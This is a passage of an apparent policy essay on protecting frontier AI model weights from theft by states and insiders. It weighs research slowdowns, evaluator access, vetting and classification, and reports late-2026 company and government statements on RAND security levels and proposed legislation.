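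A permanent slowdown sets a developer back more than a single delay does. If state-level protection made research a tenth slower, a developer would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. After two years it would have lost 2.4 months, or 40% of a six-month lead. A company that is a few months ahead of its American rivals might lose first place, and with it the influence that Anthropic gives as a reason for staying at the frontier. This is the best argument for common rules, since slowing every leading American company would leave their order unchanged. Common rules would not slow foreign competitors, so the lead over China would still shrink.

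Investors may mind a postponed release less than executives fear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, but it counts a little against the claim that markets will always punish caution.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to learn about dangerous models, because most of what they know has come from evaluators who can use the models and staff who can talk about them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, with "employee-like access" to its models. Each of these people could steal the weights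 or be targeted by someone who wants to. If each person with access has a one in a thousand chance a year of trying to steal the weights, as assumed earlier, adding 20 evaluators to a group of 50 raises the yearly chance of an attempt from 4.9% to 6.8%.

Companies can avoid most of this increase. Evaluators need to question a model, read test results and inspect how staff work, and they could do most of that in a secure room with a restricted interface, without access to the weights file. Slow or selective clearance would harm scrutiny more, because a company or government could keep out an inconvenient evaluator by delaying the paperwork. A developer that wants strong security and outside oversight should clear a pool of evaluators before it tightens the rules, as it would clear its own engineers.

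Although Arnold has written books about the harms of government secrecy, he wants the law to treat high-risk models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. An employee who publicly warned that such a model was unsafe might then be committing a crime. RAND's SL4 and SL5 do not require classification. They concern whether an attacker can take the weights, and a company can secure the weights while publishing its safety tests. Combining weight security with classification would give up public scrutiny to protect information that is often less dangerous than the model itself.

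Narayanan and Kapoor object to policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands, because these concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few organisations that may fail. Defending weights against states this early would have some of that effect. Only the richest developers could afford separate buildings and special chips, and if governments supplied the security clearances, they could also decide who worked on the models. But a developer that secures its weights can still sell access to the model, and others remain free to train their own. Leaving the weights exposed would not spread control very widely either, because the most likely thief in this case is a powerful state that would keep the model to itself.

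Vetting could also shrink the pool of researchers. After the arrest at OpenAI, which involved a Saudi citizen with US permanent residence, the campaign group Humans First warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China. If a rule excluded people by nationality, American laboratories would lose many of their best staff, some of whom might join competitors. Individual checks and two-person controls would also cover American citizens whom a foreign agency might recruit. RAND's higher security levels depend more on such controls than on where an employee was born.

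The burden is easier to bear if developers survey staff about stricter working conditions before imposing them, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends. A trial on internal models would also show how much research slows down, a figure missing from almost every argument about acting early.

### What companies and officials said in late 2026

Anthropic made the most concrete statement on weight security between October and December. On 30 November, Amodei said the company was postponing its next training run to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (quoted in Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its methods.

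The company also reported fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which Amodei said was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, and it could reflect a thorough search as easily as weak security to begin with. The company is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which removes some of the ways a state could get in. Claude is helping to write the replacements, so Anthropic will need to check them for new flaws, including any that Claude introduces.

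These measures go beyond what the ASL-3 report described, and the isolated clusters resemble what RAND expects at higher security levels. Anthropic's list of approved programs already counts as an SL4 measure, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. However, Anthropic enforces its limits on outbound data in the network, whereas SL4 calls for enforcing them in hardware. A few advanced measures are not enough to reach a security level, because an attacker will choose the weakest remaining route.

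In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. It added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level, as Gupta reports. The company in effect answered its own reasoning of May 2025, since it now described the gap as one it was spending heavily to close.

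The Financial Times report of 4 December gives less certain evidence of the companies' exact security level. Rosen told the paper that Anthropic and OpenAI were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports Anthropic's reply that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's systems. That is a fair objection to a precise rating, but it does not affect the conclusion that the company lacks protection against states, since Anthropic had said the same in August. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

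US officials have described the threat more clearly than they have said who should pay to counter it. Anthropic quotes Vice President Vance's warning in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian regimes "have stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armies and surveillance, but he did not say what they had stolen. The NSA's December statement concerned the encryption that AI discoveries might break. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, responded by urging organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. That would protect other people's data if a model or its discoveries leaked, but it would not make a leak less likely.

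A legal requirement is still only a proposal. Arnold supported the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan 2025 bill that would have the NSA write a security playbook for highly sensitive AI systems. Amodei's outline for legislation would require companies to assess security risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and would let regulators block the training or use if the risk was unacceptable. Such a law would be most effective if it specified which attacker the assessment must consider. Otherwise, a company could truthfully report that criminals are unlikely to steal its weights while having no adequate defence against a foreign intelligence agency.
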